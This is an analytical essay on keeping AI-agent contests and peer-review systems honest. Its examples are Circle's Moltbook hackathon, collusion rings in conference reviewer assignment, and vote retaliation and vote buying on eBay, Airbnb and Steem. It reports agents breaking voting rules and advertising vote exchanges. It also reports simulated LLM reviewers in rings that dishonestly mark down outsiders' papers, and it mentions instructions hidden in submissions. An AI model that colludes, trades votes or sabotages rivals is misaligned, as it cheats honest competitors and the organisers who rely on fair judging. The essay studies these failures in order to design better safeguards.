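Circle's $30,000 contest on Moltbook tested a minimum vote quota. Each agent had to enter its project in one of three tracks (Agentic Commerce, Smart Contract or Skill), vote for five other projects no earlier than a day after the contest opened, and use the required format for submissions and votes. Circle wanted agents to discuss a wide range of projects, and to see whether they could follow instructions with several parts. It also wanted to avoid a deadlock in which agents could neither submit nor vote because each step depended on the other.

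Agents got the detailed rules from *Usdc Hackathon*, a skill on ClawHub, a site that distributes skills for OpenClaw. To vote for a project, an agent posted a comment under it with a set tag followed by the agent's reasons. Agents were told to check that the code and any deployed contract existed, and to give the project up to five points each for completion, technical depth, creativity, usefulness and presentation. They were to vote only for projects that scored at least 15 out of 25. This threshold could clash with the quota, since an agent that found only four projects worth 15 points had to break one of the two rules or give up the prize. The skill set no maximum number of votes and did not ban self-votes.

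The contest drew 204 submissions and 9,712 comments, of which 1,851 counted as votes. But 499 of those votes (27 per cent) went to invalid submissions. Some agents left out the required tag or put it in the body of the post instead of the title. Others invented tracks to suit their projects. Moltbook accepted these posts anyway, so other agents wasted votes on them.

The contest's 1,352 valid votes were enough for 270 agents to meet the quota of five, more than the number of submissions. But many of the agents with leading projects had not cast five valid votes. Circle reports that some of these projects would have won if their agents had followed all the rules. The prizes went instead to ClawRouter, which lets agents pay for their own use of language models, ClawShield, which checks skills for malicious code, and MoltDAO, a voting system for agents. Circle's *Meet the Winners of Our First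 USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) notes that some of the most heavily discussed projects did not win.

Some of the agents that missed the quota had voted for themselves, or several times for the same project. This meant they had returned to the site after submitting and knew how to vote, so Circle concludes that they chose not to follow the rules. But an agent that starts each session without memory of earlier ones may have lost count, or counted five comments on one project as five votes. Showing each agent a tally of its votes would have prevented such mistakes, but the votes were ordinary comments, and Moltbook had no reason to treat them differently from any others.

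Some agents also advertised vote exchanges. One post attracted 99 comments, but Circle gives no count of completed trades. The company acknowledges that its rules did not forbid exchanges. The skill instructed agents to vote solely on the judging criteria, and a strict reader could take that to rule out exchanges, but the line appeared in a warning about instructions hidden in submissions. Circle suggests that future organisers explicitly ban exchanges and see whether that helps.

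Humans may have been responsible for some of this. When Circle asked chatbots to write a similar offer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, and GPT-5.2 Thinking wrote one with a warning that it might break contest rules. Circle takes this as a sign that a person may have written the post or steered the agent that did. This is weak evidence because one of the two models wrote the offer, and an agent told to win might behave differently from a chatbot. The most upvoted comment on the contest announcement is better evidence of human activity, since it was the opening of the *Bee Movie* script, an old internet joke.

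Moltbook's records can't settle the question because, as *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) points out, the site does not verify who is behind an account. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that many owners were at least present while their agents worked. The contest is therefore good evidence of what happens when accounts on an agent platform compete for money, but weaker evidence of what agents do when left alone. The difference may matter little to an organiser, because a traded vote distorts the result whether the idea came from an agent or its owner.

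### How agents vote when nothing requires them to

Without a quota, most content on Moltbook as a whole gets no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from about 120,000 agents between 27 January and 9 March 2026, and found that 53.9 per cent of the posts and 97.3 per cent of the comments had no upvotes. Posts received about 6 downvotes for every 1,000 upvotes, whereas on Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook imitates, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 per cent of votes.

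The votes that agents did cast were only weakly correlated with the content features that Zerhoudi and colleagues measured. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation was 0.063 between a post's upvotes and its length, and 0.018 between its upvotes and whether it contained a link. Upvotes correlated more strongly with the number of comments, at 0.317, probably because a post with early upvotes appears higher in the feed, where more agents see it and respond.

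These figures don't support Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that the votes carry no signal. Length and links are poor measures of quality, and when most posts have no upvotes and a few have thousands, a correlation of this kind can be close to zero even if better posts get more votes. A more worrying finding is that the ten authors who produced the most content that an automatic classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious received 368 upvotes for every downvote, nearly twice the ratio for the whole site.

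Even the raw vote counts on Moltbook are uncertain. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, whose data cover 27,269 agents up to 5 February, list four posts with between 586,000 and 731,000 upvotes each. Zerhoudi and colleagues have data that run a month longer, but their most upvoted post has 7,858. Moltbook may have deleted fake votes in the meantime, or the later collection may have missed those four posts. Either way, a Moltbook score is not a reliable count of the agents that liked something.

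### Do enforced rules work better than written ones?

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the lack of votes to how agents receive instructions. Moltbook's reference file encouraged upvoting, but for most of the period the checklist agents ran at each heartbeat omitted it. To test this, they compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, found six changes, and measured activity in the week before and the week after each change. They conclude that hard constraints work and advice outside the checklist does not.

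| Date in 2026 | Change | Form | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Enforced | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Written | Posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
| 8 February | On an agent's first day, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community | Enforced | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 → 4.0 |
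| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Written, perhaps also enforced | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 → 4,167 |
| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser advice on following others | Enforced and written | Posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice to post less and upvote more | Written | Posts per day: 33,868 → 17,616 |

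The table does not fit the conclusion well. Zerhoudi and colleagues count the February ban on cryptocurrency promotion and the March checklist as constraints that worked, but agents received both as written instructions in a file. Moltbook may have backed the ban with software at some point, since SkillsCat's *moltbook*, a copy of a later instruction file, describes automatic removal of such posts. The checklist mainly advised agents not to post just because time had passed, and an agent could have ignored that. The enforced limit on comments had no visible effect, and the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent after the puzzle was introduced.

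The first-day caps can't explain most of the 88 per cent fall in activity that followed them, although the fall appears to be the study's strongest result. New agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day under a cap of three, so either the software did not fully apply the cap or the study defined the first day differently from the platform.

The drop in comments is even harder to explain. If an action is a post or a comment, new agents went from an average of about 29 comments on their first day to 0.4. The earlier limit already held every agent to 100 comments a day. The cap of 20 would have lowered the average most if 29 per cent of new agents had been writing 100 comments each and the rest none, and even then the average would have been almost six. Something else must have reduced commenting, unless the earlier limit wasn't working either.

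The caps probably reduced activity to some extent, but the 88 per cent figure can't show by how much, because comments fell across the whole site. They peaked at 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February and dropped below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, as bulk posting took over. A restriction on new agents would not have stopped older ones from commenting. The number of new agents also nearly tripled between the two weeks, and many may have been programs that only posted.

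The drop in cryptocurrency posts has a similar problem. Their number fell by 83 per cent, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, which implies that all posts there fell by about 80 per cent. Cryptocurrency posts would therefore have fallen by about 80 per cent even if the ban had not changed their share.

Only the March change tested an instruction to vote. Over the next four days, one more comment in every 250 received an upvote. The new checklist also told agents to upvote posts, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. Daily posts halved, which may be an effect of the advice to post less. It may also be the end of the surge that followed the February puzzle, since posting remained above its pre-surge level.

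None of the comparisons had a control group of agents that stayed under the old rules. The changes also came so close together that the week after one change often included the next. Moltbook could run a much better test with little effort by giving a new checklist or limit to a random half of its agents and comparing the two groups over the same days.

Software can refuse a sixth vote, and an organiser doesn't need such a test to know that. SkillsCat's copy describes a server that rejects an agent's request once the agent reaches a limit and tells it how long to wait. It is still unclear how to get agents to do things that software can't check, such as reading an entry before voting on it. In Circle's contest, many agents didn't follow the written rules even though a prize depended on them. Moltbook gives some reason to put the important steps in the checklist, where an agent will at least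 come across them at every heartbeat.

### Choosing between disqualification, deductions and automatic enforcement

Disqualifying agents that don't vote can remove the best entries from the contest. Suppose again that twenty of the sixty agents skip voting, and that the other forty vote well enough to rank the entries correctly. If skipping is unrelated to quality, at least one of the three best entries drops out with a probability of 71 per cent, and the third prize goes on average to the fourth- or fifth-best entry. If the skippers instead include two thirds of the twenty best entries, the third prize goes on average to about the ninth-best. Circle's experience suggests that something like this can happen. Disqualification also makes the contest easier to rig if the votes are random, because an entry then typically needs only six votes to take third place among the remaining forty.

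Threatening to remove agents that don't vote is worthwhile if it makes them vote, because then nobody has to carry out the threat. The Gemini observatory also removes the proposals of applicants who miss its reviewing deadline, but an astronomer who loses a proposal will probably remember the deadline next time. An agent in a five-day contest may not learn that it has lost its place until the results come out.

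A milder penalty is to deduct one vote from an agent's own entry for each vote it fails to cast. Withholding a vote lowers one rival's total by one, but the deduction lowers the agent's own total by one against every rival, so the agent no longer has a strategic reason to withhold. If an entry received twelve votes and its agent cast three of its five, the entry would finish with ten and typically still win a prize. If the agent cast none, the entry would finish with seven and typically lose. The deduction is also less harsh on an agent that honestly found only four projects worth supporting. It won't make an agent with a hopeless entry vote, but neither will disqualification. Reducing the weight of the agent's own ballot instead would achieve little, because an agent that doesn't want to vote doesn't need the weight.

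Automatic enforcement avoids most of these losses by catching the problem while the agent can still fix it. The organiser could hold each entry as a draft and accept it as final only once its agent has cast five valid votes. Agents could vote on drafts, so the deadlock that worried Circle would not arise. Colosseum already had most of the features this requires. It let agents vote on drafts, accepted only tags from a fixed list, required a human to claim each agent before it could submit, and offered a status request that returned each agent's next steps. Adding a line such as "three of five votes cast" to that status would let even an agent with no memory of the previous day see how many votes it still owed.

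The same software can reject self-votes, repeated votes and votes beyond the maximum, and it should check each entry's format before voting starts. Organizers can then reserve disqualification for conduct that somebody has to judge, such as paying for votes, but even then they need to use it carefully. Colosseum warned that it might disqualify projects with suspicious voting patterns, and under such a policy an owner could try to get a rival disqualified by sending it a burst of fake votes.

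I would enforce the vote quota in software and reserve the deduction for agents that run out of time, unless the organiser is willing to lose good entries to make a point. Neither measure stops an agent from unlocking its entry by voting for the first five projects on the list. That agent has met every condition the software can check, and its votes count as much as those of an agent that read all sixty projects.

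## Assigning judges to entries

An agent can vote for the first five projects on the list only if the organiser lets it choose what to judge, as Circle and Colosseum both did. Free choice is the simplest arrangement, but it makes collusion easy. If six of the sixty agents agree to support one another, each can give its five votes to the other five, so every member's entry starts with five votes. Free choice also gives the organiser no control over coverage, so entries near the top of the list may get dozens of readers and those at the bottom none.

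The organiser can instead ask for bids. Each agent looks through the titles and summaries and names the entries it would like to judge. Software then assigns the same number of judges to every entry, following the bids as far as it can. Large computer-science conferences work this way. Or the organiser can draw the judges at random.

When the organiser assigns each agent five entries, the agent has to score or rank them, because voting for all five would not separate them. This lets an agent mark a rival down, whereas before it could only withhold a vote. Under random assignment, however, it can't choose which rivals it judges, and has only a 5 in 59 chance of being assigned any particular one. Letting agents bid for entries gives them back that choice. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues discuss "torpedo reviewing" in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*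 (2020), where a reviewer bids for a paper she dislikes in order to get it rejected.

### How collusion rings exploit bidding

Conferences collect bids because their software estimates reviewers' expertise only roughly. It compares the text of each submission with a reviewer's past papers and gives the pair a similarity score. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains how bids changed that score at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Scores ran from 0 to 1, and an "eager" bid raised a score to the power of 0.25. An eager bid therefore moved a reviewer from 0.5 to 0.84, ahead of a better-matched reviewer at 0.8 who had not bid.

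A collusion ring can exploit bidding without hacking the review system. Its members tell one another the titles of their anonymous submissions, bid on them, and give high marks to those they are assigned. According to Times Higher Education's *researchers plot promotions using conference collusion rings*, three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such rings. The computer scientist Michael Littman, who publicised them in 2021, said many more scholars then contacted him about the practice.

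Members of the early rings seem mostly to have known each other, but by 2026 strangers were colluding too. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reproduces public posts in which reviewers look for partners for a named conference and offer a high score in return for one. In August 2026, AAAI told its members that it had received evidence of coordinated bidding and would not match reviewers who had bid on each other's papers (AAAI, 2026), a remedy discussed in the next section.

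Reviewers can bid freely, and a conference cannot check whether their interest is genuine. In Xing and Brian's simulated conference of 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, a reviewer who did not bid had a 0.3 per cent chance of being assigned a particular paper. Bidding raised this to 31 per cent. Reviewers who also manipulated the text comparison, for example by trimming their publication list to resemble the paper, had an 86 per cent chance.

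Dropping bids and assigning judges by text matching alone would not be enough to prevent collusion. In *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah note that people generally consider text matching safe from collusion, and look for ways to manipulate it. Manipulation would be even easier with agents than with academics, because an owner can rewrite an agent's profile in seconds to match a friend's entry.

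### Capping the chance of any pairing

The usual software picks the assignment with the highest total similarity, so a reviewer who pushes her similarity score with a paper high enough is certain to get it. Jecmen and colleagues proposed limiting the probability that any reviewer is assigned any particular paper. Their software first calculates the probabilities that maximize expected total similarity within that limit. It then randomly draws an assignment that matches those probabilities and respects everyone's workload.

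Suppose an entry needs one judge, and three agents match it with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The usual software always picks the agent with the highest score. If the weakest match raises its score to 1.0 by bidding, it is certain to get the entry. If each agent's chance of being assigned is capped at 50 per cent, the software picks between the top two with equal chances, so the cheating agent gets the entry only half the time. When everyone is honest, the expected score under the cap is 0.85, which is 94 per cent of the best possible.

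Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. A 50 per cent cap kept 90.8 per cent of the maximum similarity. They then added simulated bids, including those of one cheat. Without a cap, the reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to a paper never received it if she didn't bid and always did if she bid dishonestly. The hundredth-ranked reviewer could still get it more than a quarter of the time. The cap limited every cheat's chance of getting the paper to 50 per cent, but it slightly raised the chance for those from distant fields, because each paper now had more possible reviewers.

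A 50 per cent cap does much less against a ring, because it applies to each pair separately. If all five allies of an entry in our contest bid enough to reach the cap, an average of 2.5 of its five judges will be allies. If the draws were independent, the entry would get at least one ally as a judge 97 per cent of the time.

Jecmen and colleagues studied limiting how often particular reviewers end up on the same paper. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. But their software can efficiently keep members of the same group, such as a university department, off the same paper. With random groups of 15 reviewers, this did not reduce similarity any further. The organiser has to know the groups, however, and grouping by department would miss strangers who met in a chat room. For agents, the groups could be the clusters of accounts with shared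 funding described earlier, though the errors in those clusters would carry over.

Xing and Brian point out that randomness also stops colluders from checking on each other. A colluder sees the reviews of her own paper but not her partner's bids, so if he isn't assigned her paper, she can't tell whether he bid and lost or never bid. Without randomisation, the most sophisticated colluders in their simulation got the paper they wanted 67 per cent of the time, so three failures in a row would happen by bad luck less than 4 per cent of the time and would look suspicious. With randomised assignment, the success rate fell to 31 per cent, and three failures in a row would happen by bad luck a third of the time. A colluder who tolerated that many failures would also be tolerating partners who never bid. But this only works against partners who distrust each other, so it wouldn't stop an owner with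 six agents, who doesn't need to check on any of them.

AAAI used a capped, randomised assignment to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers for its 2026 conference. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which also penalises assigning past co-authors to the same paper. In the first phase, it kept 97.2 per cent of the achievable match quality and cut the number of co-author pairs from 1,028 to 158. Bids still had a large influence, as more than half of the 16,010 reviewers who had bid positively on at least one paper received only papers they had bid on.

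### How likely an entry is to meet an ally

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, worked out how far a ring can reach under random assignment and under bidding. Suppose that *A* competitors judge one another and each entry gets *R* judges, drawn at random from the other *A* − 1. If the entry's author has *m* allies among them, each judge is an ally with probability *m*/(*A* − 1), so the expected number of allies is

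*E* = *Rm*/(*A* − 1).

The chance of meeting at least one ally lies between 1 − e^(−*E*) and *E*. It can't exceed *E* because the probability that something happens at least once is never more than the expected number of times it happens. The lower limit comes from considering the judges as drawn one by one. The first is an outsider with probability 1 − *m*/(*A* − 1). Each outsider drawn leaves fewer in the pool, so the next judge is less likely to be one. The chance that all *R* judges are outsiders is therefore at most (1 − *m*/(*A* − 1))^*R*, which is at most e^(−*E*).

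In the sixty-agent contest, each entry has five judges, and a member of a ring of six has five allies among the 59 possible judges. This gives an *E* of 25/59, or 0.42, so the chance of having at least one ally as a judge is between 35 and 42 per cent. The exact figure is 37 per cent, since the chance of missing all five allies is 54/59 × 53/58 × 52/57 × 51/56 × 50/55, or 63 per cent. Under free choice, each member would be certain to have an ally as a judge, and the ring as a whole could exchange 30 favours, compared with an expected two and a half or so under random assignment.

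For bidding, Li and colleagues assume that the organiser grants each ally's bid independently with probability *p*, and then fills the remaining places at random. All *m* bids fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance of meeting an ally is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

For our ring of six, this minimum is 41 per cent if the organiser grants one bid in ten and 83 per cent if she grants three in ten. It doesn't depend on the number of competitors. Under random assignment, by contrast, the chance of meeting an ally would fall to about 0.4 per cent if the contest grew to 6,000 agents and the ring stayed at six.

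Adding entrants may not help much in a contest among agents, because a ring can grow too. A ring of 60 among 600 agents has an *E* of 0.49, slightly more than a ring of 6 among 60. A single owner could register all 60 members of the larger ring, so random assignment can't replace the checks on ownership described earlier.

Under the formula for bidding, an organiser who wants to keep the chance of meeting an ally below 10 per cent must grant fewer than 2.6 per cent of allies' bids against a ring of five, and fewer than 0.55 per cent against a ring of twenty. Li and colleagues suggest enforcing this with a method proposed by Jecmen and colleagues, which caps the chance that any one reviewer is assigned any one paper. If every paper needs four reviewers, a 50 per cent cap requires the software to spread the chance of getting each paper across at least eight reviewers. But a 0.55 per cent cap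 requires at least 727, which leaves bids with little influence on who reviews what.

### What happened in simulated conferences

Li and colleagues also simulated 6,660 conferences in which every participant was both an author and a reviewer. Each paper had four reviewers, and the 27 per cent of papers with the highest scores were accepted. Ring members gave one another's papers the top score. The table shows the results for a pool of 10,000 reviewers. The formulas gave the chances of meeting an ally under random assignment and with 30 per cent of bids granted, and the simulation gave the other figures.

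| | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a paper meets an ally** | | |
| Random assignment | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 34.5% | 86.8% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | at least 76% | at least 99.9% |
| **Share of the ring's papers accepted because of collusion** | | |
| Random assignment | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

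Under random assignment, an ally's top score changed the decision for about 31 per cent of the papers that received one, because the rest were too good or too bad for it to matter. Bidding is more damaging partly because it brings several allies to the same paper. A member of the ring of twenty has 19 allies, and if the organiser grants 30 per cent of their bids, nearly six allies on average qualify for the paper's four reviewer places. About 27 per cent of the ring's papers would have been accepted anyway, and collusion through bidding got a further 71 per cent accepted, so nearly all of them got in.

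Before adding any cheating, Li and colleagues adjusted the model to resemble real conferences. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference judged some of the same papers in 2021, they disagreed on 23 per cent of decisions, compared with 27 per cent in the model. This makes the 31 per cent more believable, because the effect of one inflated score depends on how noisy the honest scores are. But calibrating the model to honest behaviour can't show how many reviewers collude, how large their rings are or how often a conference grants their bids. Li and colleagues chose the 10 and 30 per cent themselves, so the 71 per cent is a result for an assumed ring and grant rate, not an estimate of how many papers rings win at NeurIPS.

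The formulas don't depend on this calibration, but the one for bidding assumes that *p* stays constant as the conference grows, which is plausible if papers and honest bidders increase together. The AAAI figures aren't enough to determine *p*. If a reviewer bids on forty papers and is assigned four of them, she gets only papers she bid on, but the conference has granted just a tenth of her bids. A colluder who bids on very few papers might have a much larger share granted.

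### Rings of language-model agents

Li and colleagues ran another 90 simulated conferences in which language models made the decisions, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Each conference had 50 agents in a single field and ran for ten rounds. Those with collusion had two rings of five agents.

Ring members nearly always gave allies the top score, as agreed, and they also marked outsiders down. With a fixed limit on submissions, DeepSeek agents in rings gave a rival's paper a dishonestly low score in 75 per cent of the cases where they could, compared with 12 per cent for agents outside the rings. For Qwen, the figures were 30 and 13 per cent.

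A ring does have a reason to knock an entry out of the top three. In our contest, a saboteur can't choose which entry moves up to replace it. If each of the 57 losing entries were equally likely to move up, a lone saboteur would gain the prize one time in 57. A ring with six losing entries would gain it six times in 57, with the same risk of being caught.

To see whether this explained the behaviour, Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own acceptances. DeepSeek members still marked outsiders down in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for non-members. For Qwen, the figures were 26 and 15 per cent. Simulated agents that only calculated their best move showed no such difference. Li and colleagues conclude that membership itself makes the models hostile to outsiders.

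The instructions listed sabotage as an option alongside the honest score, and stated the risk: a 1 per cent chance of an audit, followed by a two-round suspension. The experiment therefore shows how often these models cheat when offered the option, not how often an agent told only to judge entries would think of cheating. Comparing alliance members with other agents is more informative, because both groups had the same offer. But members also read that they belonged to an "informal alliance", and a model might take this as a hint that the game is about scheming and cheat for that reason, not out of loyalty to its allies.

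When DeepSeek agents could mark rivals down but had no rings, the total value of the accepted papers was 8 per cent higher than at honest conferences. This was probably because authors submitted more papers, not because sabotage helped the conference choose better ones. Authors chose to submit nothing in 7 per cent of their decisions, compared with 13 per cent at honest conferences, and since the conference accepted a fixed share of submissions, more papers got in.

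### Why CABAL found only modest effects

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also simulated a conference with language-model reviewers, but found that collusion had little effect on the conference as a whole. The simulation had 140 reviewers, based on real researchers' publication records, and 100 invented papers, each judged by three reviewers. In one version, a fifth of the 92 reviewers who were also authors colluded, and in another about half did, always in rings of two or three. Each version was also run without collusion, using the same papers and participants.

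Bidding helped colluders get their allies assigned to their target papers. The share of these papers with at least one ally among the reviewers rose from 30 to 72 per cent when a fifth of authors colluded, and from 28 to 77 per cent when half did. Allies scored these papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than honest reviewers did. But the average score across the whole conference rose by only 0.13 points in one version and 0.38 in the other. An independent grading model had picked the 30 best papers in advance, and the overlap between its list and the reviewers' top 30 barely changed, from 23 papers to between 22 and 23.

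These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because the 71 per cent describes a ring's own gains, whereas Zhou and colleagues' modest effects describe the whole conference. A ring of twenty among 10,000 reviewers could win every time without noticeably changing the conference average. The rings in *CABAL* were also much smaller. A paper with one or two allies rarely gets more than one inflated score out of three, and adding two points to one score raises the paper's average by about 0.7. Some colluding reviewers also had instructions to be subtle and gave scores of only about 6.4.

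The two studies agree quite well on a paper's chance of getting an ally as a reviewer. *CABAL* found that a colluder's bid on a partner's paper succeeded about 63 per cent of the time. With that rate, the formula gives a minimum of 63 per cent for a paper with one ally and 86 per cent for a paper with two, and the observed 72 to 77 per cent lies between them.

Collusion can seriously harm the people who lose their places even when it barely lowers average quality. When 5 per cent of reviewers colluded in Xing and Brian's simulation, they displaced 70 papers by honest authors out of about 1,500 accepted. Average quality fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the papers that got in were nearly as good as those they replaced. A conference might tolerate that, but in a contest with three prizes, a single successful ring can take a third or more of the prize money.

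### What random assignment costs in expertise

The loss of similarity from a cap is fairly well known. Capped assignments kept 91 per cent of the best possible similarity in Jecmen and colleagues' test and about 97 per cent at AAAI and in Xing and Brian's simulation. But these methods still favour good matches, and a purely random draw loses more. In an example data file from *CABAL*, the average similarity is 0.33 across all reviewer-paper pairs and 0.47 across the pairs that the software assigned, so a random draw would have kept only about 70 per cent of the assigned similarity. It is harder to say how much worse the judgments would be, because similarity only measures whether two texts resemble each other. Li and colleagues leave the benefits of bidding out of their comparison and list them as future work.

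Matching by expertise brings allies together even when nobody manipulates anything. In the honest version of *CABAL*, 28 to 30 per cent of the target papers already had a future colluder among their reviewers, compared with the 2 to 4 per cent expected from a random draw. People who work on the same subject review each other, and they are the people most likely to form a ring. The *A* in the formula should therefore count only reviewers who could realistically judge the entry. A ring of twenty is almost harmless among 10,000 interchangeable reviewers, but if only 100 people understand the subject and the whole ring is among them, a paper has an ally among its four reviewers 58 per cent of the time.

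The same thing happens in our contest if the organiser divides the sixty entries into three tracks of twenty and draws judges from within each track. A ring of six that enters the same track then meets an ally 83 per cent of the time, instead of 37 per cent. She should probably draw from all sixty, unless the tracks require different knowledge. Agents that run on the same few general-purpose models probably differ much less in what they know than scientists do, so drawing judges at random should reduce the quality of judging less. The exception is an agent with special tools, such as tools for testing financial software, which may be much better than the others at judging a few of the entries.

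To assign judges at random, the software shuffles the sixty agents into a circle, and each agent judges the entries of the next five. Every entry then has five judges, and any five of the other 59 agents are equally likely to be chosen. The organiser has to wait until registration closes to run the draw, because otherwise an owner could keep registering new agents until one of them drew a friend's entry. She also has to require agents to score all five of their entries. Otherwise, an agent would score its allies and skip the rest, which would give the ring back some of its choice over which entries its members judge.

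## Limiting votes given in return

The smallest collusion ring has two members, who agree to vote for each other. Each gives the other a vote that it can't use on its own entry and gets a vote for its entry in return. The trade works as well for bad entries as for good ones, which is why returned votes look suspicious. If all sixty agents in our contest traded all five of their votes, every entry would tie with five votes.

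Many votes are returned without a deal. Two agents that submit good entries and judge well will often vote for each other. Two agents with similar tastes may do the same, and some votes are returned by coincidence. Before limiting returned votes, the organiser needs some idea of how often voters return favours on purpose and how often votes are returned without a deal.

### Retaliation on eBay

After each sale on the auction site eBay, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating as soon as it arrived. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70 per cent of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have left one in 49 per cent of sales, but both did so in 64 per cent. Sellers left a rating 87 per cent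 of the time if the buyer had already done so, and 51 per cent if not.

The content of the ratings matched too, but a sale that goes wrong can annoy both sides, so matching complaints don't prove retaliation. The order of the ratings is more informative. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller went second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If shared experience were the only cause, the order shouldn't matter much. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a negative rating with one of their own, but about three days to give a negative rating after receiving a positive one.

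Buyers apparently expected sellers to retaliate. In more than 70 per cent of the sales where only the buyer complained, the buyer had waited for the seller to leave a rating first. Other unhappy buyers probably kept quiet. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record, yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 per cent of sales. Sellers also had a reason to retaliate, because eBay removed ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them, and a buyer who had just received a negative rating was more likely to agree.

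Bolton and colleagues considered two ways eBay could limit ratings given in return. It could hide both ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or a deadline had passed, or it could add a rating that only buyers gave. eBay chose the second in 2007 and kept the old ratings alongside it. One worry about hiding ratings was that traders would leave fewer of them, since many left positive ratings in the hope of getting one back.

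Other sites had already tried hiding ratings, with mixed results. When RentACoder, a marketplace for programming work, began doing so in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, and programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, ratings stayed hidden for 21 days, so neither side could respond to the other's published rating. Yet the correlation was 0.79, higher than on eBay's American or German site. Complaints were much more common on MercadoLivre, so a likely explanation is that many sales failed and both sides said so. Ratings can therefore be highly correlated without retaliation.

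### Airbnb's experiment with hidden reviews

Differences between countries or between years may have other causes. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) provides better evidence from an experiment on Airbnb. In the control group, a review appeared as soon as a guest or host submitted it. In the treatment group, it stayed hidden until both had submitted one or, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, until two weeks after checkout.

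Hiding reviews reduced both retaliation and returned praise, and average ratings fell. It also increased the number of reviews. Fradkin and his co-authors think people were curious to read what the other side had written, or wanted their own review to appear. An agent won't check for the other side's review out of curiosity unless its instructions make it do so, so an organiser shouldn't count on the same increase.

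It is less clear that the reviews became more useful. Fradkin writes in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that even with large samples, the three found no effect on market outcomes. Lower ratings also aren't necessarily more accurate. In another Airbnb experiment he describes, reviews by people who received an incentive to write them were more negative than reviews written without one, but less closely related to quality.

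### Votes for sale on Steem

Steemit, a blogging site that runs on the Steem blockchain, used votes to decide how much money each post earned. In August 2018 the blockchain issued about 53,800 units of its currency, STEEM, to posts each day, worth roughly $135,000 at that year's typical price. Each post's share depended on the votes it received in its first seven days. Authors kept at least 75 per cent of a post's earnings, and its voters shared the rest. The weight of a vote depended on the voter's stake, which was the amount of currency they had locked up in the system. Users could lend their stake to someone else.

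A market in votes soon developed. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, searched 18.2 million payments for ones where an author sent money with only a link to a recent post, and the recipient then voted for that post. They found 2.9 million, or 16 per cent of all payments. The busiest seller had made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million. Most sellers seem to have been programs, many with words like "boost" or "upvote" in their names. They rented stakes from large holders, one of whom earned more than $1.5 million this way.

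A payment with a link, followed by a vote for the linked post, has few innocent explanations, so this test probably produces few false alarms. It misses sales paid for in another currency, such as Bitcoin. The 16 per cent is a share of payments rather than votes. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so bought votes were a small fraction of all votes, but they probably had a larger share of the influence because the sellers had large stakes.

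The Steemit Team's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* explains the rule changes Steem made on 27 August 2019. Authors' share of their posts' earnings fell from 75 to 50 per cent, so to break even on a bought vote, an author needed it to add $2 to the post's earnings for every dollar it cost, up from $1.33. Another change shifted money from posts that earned less than 20 STEEM to those that earned more. Some users objected that this gave small authors a new reason to buy votes.

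Users also received a daily allowance of free downvotes, which reduce a post's earnings. Previously, a downvote used up voting power that could have earned its owner money, so users had to give up potential earnings to punish a vote buyer. According to *The Future*, a post by the vote seller Smartsteem, the new rules let someone whose full upvote was worth $10 take $2.50 away from a post without giving up any earnings.

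Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* that upvotes by bots and payments to bots fell significantly after the change. People also upvoted less and wrote fewer posts and comments, and pairs of users downvoted each other more. The researchers attribute all this to the free downvotes. But the other two changes took effect at the same time, so comparing activity before and after can't separate their effects. The cut in authors' earnings alone would have made buying votes less attractive.

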